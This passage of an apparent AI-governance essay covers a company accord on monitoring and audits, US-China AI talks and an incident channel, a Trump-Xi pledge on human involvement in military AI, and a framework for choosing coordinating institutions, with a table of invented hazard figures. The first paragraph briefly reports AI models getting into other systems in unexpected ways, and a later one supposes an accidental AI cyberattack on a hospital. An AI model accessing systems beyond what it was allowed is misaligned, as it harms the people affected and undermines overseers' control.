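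The Accord gained deadlines on December 3, when officials met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The controls should stop models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways, as happened at Hugging Face in July. The Accord therefore addresses part of the work of preventing accidents. But it sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model such a limit would reduce the risk far more than audits do. Each company also hires its own auditor.

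The United States and China began talking about AI during their trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run outlet. In late September the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the U.S. statement uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) in the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

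The channel needs a lot of work before it can carry a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which are serious enough to pass on. They would probably also need dedicated technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on cases with serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would leave out many of the near misses that are most useful for setting standards. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

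Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced the next day that the two would set up "joint guardrails", without saying what they would contain or when they would apply. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent gave one specific commitment, that neither side would launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

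If the promise holds, it sets a minimum level of human authority for the two leading AI powers, in the field where competitors have the strongest reason to go lower. But neither "major" nor "involved" has a public definition, so an officer who approves a list of targets in five seconds could count as involved. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a foreign inspector would have to see how an army makes its decisions. Either country could still keep the promise out of self-interest, since generals dislike losing control.

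The race continued around these talks. The US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported that Trump said after the meeting that "whoever wins SI wins". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A published definition of a reportable incident would be a better sign of progress there than another statement about guardrails.

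### Choosing the lightest body that works

An adviser can take one job at a time and ask these questions in order:

1. Who could undercut the rule? If they are all in one country, its government can pass a law, and no international body is necessary.
2. Does anybody gain much by cheating? If not, a standards body will do. Most countries want to hear about a flaw in a model they share.
3. How quickly would the others have to notice? Where a cheater needs a year to gain a dangerous lead, companies may be able to watch each other through evaluators. Where it needs ten weeks, inspectors probably have to be there permanently.
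4. Could a single violation be impossible to undo? Then penalties come too late, and the body must be able to stop work beforehand, through licenses or a computing switch.
5. Who can dismiss the body, and what happens if nobody does anything? Its powers should lapse unless members renew them. If nobody can say how it would end, the adviser should go back to the next lighter option and accept more of the original risk.

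The fifth question matters because a coordinating actor adds a danger of its own. The table starts from the illustrative 0.5% yearly hazard that remains after perfect hardening, and uses invented figures for how much hazard each actor would remove and add.

| Arrangement | Original hazard left, per year | Hazard the body adds | Total | Chance of disaster in 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
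| No coordinating actor | 0.50% | 0 | 0.50% | 22% |
| Industry agreement | 0.42% | 0.01% | 0.43% | 19% |
| Treaty with inspection | 0.22% | 0.03% | 0.25% | 12% |
| World government | 0.05% | 0.35% | 0.40% | 18% |

With these numbers, the treaty is a better choice than the world government, even though the world government removes the most danger. Somebody who thinks the world government has a 0.1% chance per year of turning tyrannical would choose it instead, and there is no good evidence for that figure or the one used here. When the totals are close, the weaker institution is the better choice, because members can strengthen a treaty later but may be unable to weaken a world government.

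Starting with light measures is risky if AI advances quickly, because negotiating inspections can take years. Governments can reduce that risk by preparing stricter measures in advance. They could register large data centers now, train inspectors, and require new chips to support a lock that stays off until it is needed. The chip requirement needs the most care, because anyone who later gets hold of the keys could use the locks for their own ends.
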